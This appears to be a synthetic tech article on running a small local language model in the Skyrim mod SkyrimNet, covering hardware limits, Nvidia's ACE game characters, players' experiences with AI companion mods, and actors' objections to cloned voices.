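Only the writing speed in the table was measured on RTX Spark, and it would be lower in conversation than on Nvidia's programming prompts. The table also leaves out the game's own use of the graphics processor. If Skyrim took half of the processor's time, the wait could grow to more than two seconds. That is slow for a conversation but bearable when the character has a reason to pause, such as a shopkeeper looking for something on a shelf.

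A cloud model would probably take longer. NVIDIA measured 2.4 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and using that figure instead of the quarter of a second for processing the prompt raises the total to 3.3 seconds. The time spent choosing an action matters less, because Lucan is already talking while it happens. Bolt would take about a third of a second to choose one, given a 1,000-token prompt and a 30-token answer.

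A 32 GB laptop should have enough memory. Bolt takes 6.2 GB if the runtime loads the whole file. Rough estimates for the rest are 2 GB for speech recognition, 3 GB for a good voice program, 10 GB for Skyrim with many mods and 5 GB for Windows, which brings the total to about 26 GB. An older gaming PC with an 8 GB graphics card would run out of graphics memory. Bolt needs only about 4 GB on a separate card, but the two speech programs would bring the total to 9 GB, not counting the game.

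On RTX Spark, Windows has to translate both Skyrim and SkyrimNet, because Bethesda built the PC version of the game for x86 processors and the mod runs inside the game's process. The language model can avoid translation by running in a separate native program, but Whisper normally runs inside the mod. According to SkyrimNet's release notes (2026), Whisper has worked on other makers' graphics processors as well as Nvidia's since January, but it would take a test on an RTX Spark machine to show whether it runs well under translation.

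### Nvidia's own game characters

Nvidia has been working on talking characters for several years under the name ACE. Its first demonstration, in 2023, also featured a shopkeeper, who owned a ramen restaurant. The models later moved onto the player's PC. KitGuru's *Nvidia brings updates to RTX on Unreal Engine and Nvidia ACE* reports that Nvidia made Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, available to studios as a plugin for local characters.

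By the Gamescom fair in August 2026, players could use ACE in a commercial game. Wilson's *Nvidia reveals new RTX Remix projects, new GeForce game bundle and more* describes PUBG Ally, a computer-controlled teammate in the shooter PUBG that responds to voice commands. The next game to use ACE is Aniimo, in which players will talk and coordinate with a creature that accompanies them.

These are easier jobs than controlling Skyrim's characters. A teammate in a shooter has a limited set of things to do, such as fetching ammunition or covering a doorway, and the game's studio can build each action for the model. SkyrimNet has biographies for more than 3,000 characters, and its volunteer developers have to add actions to a game they didn't write. They also can't tune the prompts for a single model, because users can connect almost any model.

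Nvidia also offers studios a kit that is similar to SkyrimNet's chain of programs. TweakTown's *NVIDIA launches ACE Game Agent SDK Beta for in-game AI companions* (2026) describes plugins for the game engine Unreal Engine 5 that recognize speech, run the language model and generate the spoken reply on the player's graphics processor.

On 24 November, NVIDIA's *What's New for Game Developers* (2026) announced version 1.8 of the In-Game Inferencing SDK, a toolkit for running AI models within a game. It improved support for RTX Spark and updated the built-in copies of llama.cpp and whisper.cpp, a similar program for speech. It also added Parakeet, a speech recognition model. Because Bolt E4B runs in llama.cpp, a studio could probably use it in this toolkit with little extra work. The SDK can also now use a priority-setting function in Vulkan, a system that games use to control the graphics processor.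 That should help a game keep its frame rate while the model generates a character's reply.

### What players have found with similar mods

No test of Bolt in Skyrim has been published, so the closest evidence comes from other models and mods. Kalogiros (2026), in *I Built an AI Companion That Actually Plays With You*, praises the existing systems for role-play but finds them slow, unreliable at performing actions and "terrible at complex instruction sets". Kalogiros has a reason to be critical, having built a rival, a talking dog called Varkos that runs on local models and can fight, fetch and carry things in Skyrim. But one complaint is easy to check, that popular demonstrations often hide the wait by cutting straight from the player's question to the character's answer. An uncut recording of Bolt in the game would be more informative than another benchmark.

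A larger model doesn't guarantee sensible actions. PC Gamer's *This Skyrim mod that makes NPCs AI chatterboxes* describes how a ChatGPT-based companion repeatedly failed the easiest puzzle in the game and nearly got his character killed when Chris Livingston, one of the magazine's writers, tried it. Missing information may be part of the problem, because a model can only solve a stone-turning puzzle if the mod tells it which symbols the stones show.

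Keeping characters in the game's world is another difficulty. VoxelSparrow describes *tamriel-actor 7B* as a 7-billion-parameter local model specially trained for Mantella, an older Skyrim mod for AI conversation, and says it should play any character it is given and react with confusion if the player mentions something modern. Bolt has no such training in Elder Scrolls history, so it would depend more on the prompt. If asked who rules the nearby city of Whiterun, it might invent a name unless the mod supplied the right one.

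Players will also try to talk characters out of their roles. Bolt's weak IHEval score with reasoning off suggests that some of these attempts would succeed. Repetition is harder to predict, since benchmarks seldom have a character greet the same customer dozens of times. Small models tend to reuse the same phrases, and earlier replies in the prompt can make this more likely.

Some strange character behaviour comes from bugs in SkyrimNet rather than from the model, Bolt. The mod's spring releases fixed a bug that made characters chase the player forever if their speech failed to play, and another that made travelling companions stop on the road to face each other when they talked.

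These problems haven't put players off. *Modding Skyrim With Generative AI* (Paz, Freitas and Rolim, 2025) reports that Mantella has more than 200,000 downloads and that videos of it can reach millions of views.

### Cloned voices and invented lines

Cloning a character's voice from recordings in the game is the usual way to keep it familiar when the character says new things, and SkyrimNet has tools for this. Skyrim's actors recorded their lines for the game as written, years before such cloning was practical. They object that a mod can now make their voices say anything, including things they would have refused to record.

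The dispute became public in 2023, when actors protested against mods that used copies of their voices, some of them in sexual scenes. Nexus Mods, the largest mod website, said at the time that it allowed AI-generated material. It said it might remove such material after a credible complaint from someone whose work had been used, which leaves actors to find the copies themselves.

The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike against major game companies in July 2024, largely over AI. The agreement its members approved a year later requires those companies to follow consent and disclosure rules for digital copies of performers, but volunteers who make mods haven't signed it. Modders usually defend their work by saying they do it for free and out of affection for the game. That is true of SkyrimNet, but it doesn't address the objection of an actor who never agreed to take part. The defence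 is also weaker when Nvidia uses the mod to promote laptops, even if it supplies only the language model and no voices.

Players can instead use ready-made voices from the speech company Inworld, which SkyrimNet has supported since April. This lets a character speak without copying anyone in the original cast, but Lucan would sound like a different man whenever the conversation returned to his written lines.

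Writers also complain that generated talk dilutes dialogue that someone wrote for a purpose. SkyrimNet leaves the quest dialogue alone, but its bards can sing new songs, with lyrics by a language model and music from the AI service Suno. The mod mutes the game's original bard recordings while they perform. Bethesda's Todd Howard, who directed Skyrim, said in 2025 that he sees AI as a tool and that creative intention has to come from human artists.
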